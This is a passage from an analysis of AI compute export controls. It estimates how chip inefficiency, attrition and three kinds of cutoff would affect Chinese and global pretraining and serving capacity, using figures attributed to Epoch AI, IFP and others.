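Huawei's chips have a similar disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's computing equipment uses 170 MW, or about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. If servers and networks double an H100's power use from 0.7 kW to 1.4 kW, Horinger still uses about 50% more. Running one H100-equivalent for a year at Horinger takes about 18,400 kWh, which would cost roughly $1,500 at 8 cents per kWh. Renting an H800 for a year at StepFun's price would cost $17,500, so power is a tolerable expense for anyone who has the chips.

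China is also better placed to supply the extra power that inefficient chips need. Hausenloy quotes the economist Sam Hammond as saying that China added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while American production was flat. Inefficient chips would be a bigger problem for the United States if it lost its chip supply from Taiwan, because American operators already struggle to find power for new sites.

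Losing chips to wear is slower. Cao and colleagues kept only 10% spares for their second-hand V100s. If 5% of a fleet's working chips failed permanently each year, 86% would remain after three years. Serving would lose about 14% of its capacity, one small group of chips at a time. Pretraining would lose more, because every failure interrupts the whole run.

Lost growth in computing capacity matters far more than either effect. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a fleet that added no chips for a year would end up with about 30% of the capacity it would otherwise have had, even if no chip failed.

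### Three kinds of cutoff

"Losing leading-edge chips" can describe quite different situations, and they don't hurt the same workloads.

| Cutoff | Pretraining | Rollouts and serving |
|---|---|---|
| A performance ceiling, with plenty of H20-class chips | needs 6.7 times as many chips as on H100s | little loss in small batches; large loss in big batches and prefill |
| No new leading-edge chips, existing fleets intact | runs of today's size continue; much larger ones crowd out other work | capacity stops growing while demand rises |
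| No new accelerators or HBM of any kind | as above, with more interruptions as chips age | capacity slowly shrinks |

From late 2023 to April 2025, China faced roughly a performance ceiling on the chips it could import, and the original claim fits this case best. IFP thought China had about a million H20s by the end of that period, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s. They would have needed 120 days for the hypothetical frontier run if linked together, which no operator has tried. Their combined memory bandwidth equaled that of 1.2 million H100s, so decoding and rollouts lost little performance, at least for models whose attention suits the chip. Policy updates and the processing of long prompts lost almost as much as pretraining did.

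With enough supply, a developer under a ceiling can also keep its older H800s and A100s for training and buy H20s for everything else. The ceiling then hurts pretraining less than the specifications suggest, until a training run needs more compute than the older chips can provide.

**A halt to new leading-edge chips** would do no immediate harm if existing fleets stayed in place. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could repeat the 200,000-chip run every year using 5% of its capacity. A run ten times larger would take 49%, so the halt would limit the size of new models.

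Serving could fill the fleet sooner than that. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If serving takes 60% of a frozen fleet, pretraining takes 5%, and serving's needs grow at that rate, serving would use up the remaining capacity in about six months, leaving no room for experiments or rollouts. In practice the lab would raise prices or turn users away, as Zhipu did. Heim's view fits this kind of cutoff well, except that the lab also couldn't do the next much larger pretraining run.

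A halt that applies to only one country also puts its companies at a price disadvantage. Serving V4-Pro on the GB300 already costs roughly a fourteenth as much as on the H20. A Chinese company could still serve users at home, where its rivals have the same chips, but it would struggle to compete abroad without subsidies.

**A halt to all new accelerators and HBM** would also deprive Chinese developers of their domestic alternative, since Ascend chips need HBM. That alternative is still small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from IFP for 2026, with Huawei producing the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, against 6.89 million for the United States.

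Memory explains much of this. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would deliver less performance per gigabyte. A halt to HBM in the next two years would therefore stop Chinese production just as its main bottleneck was easing.

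If production stopped worldwide, every developer would be limited to the existing 20 million or so H100-equivalents. Pretraining at today's scale would continue easily, because the hypothetical run would take about 0.25% of those chips' annual capacity. The largest labs could also take chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But doubling their share would add only as much compute as seven months of normal growth used to. New factories take years to build, as CNAS notes, so after that the labs could expand one workload only by cutting another.
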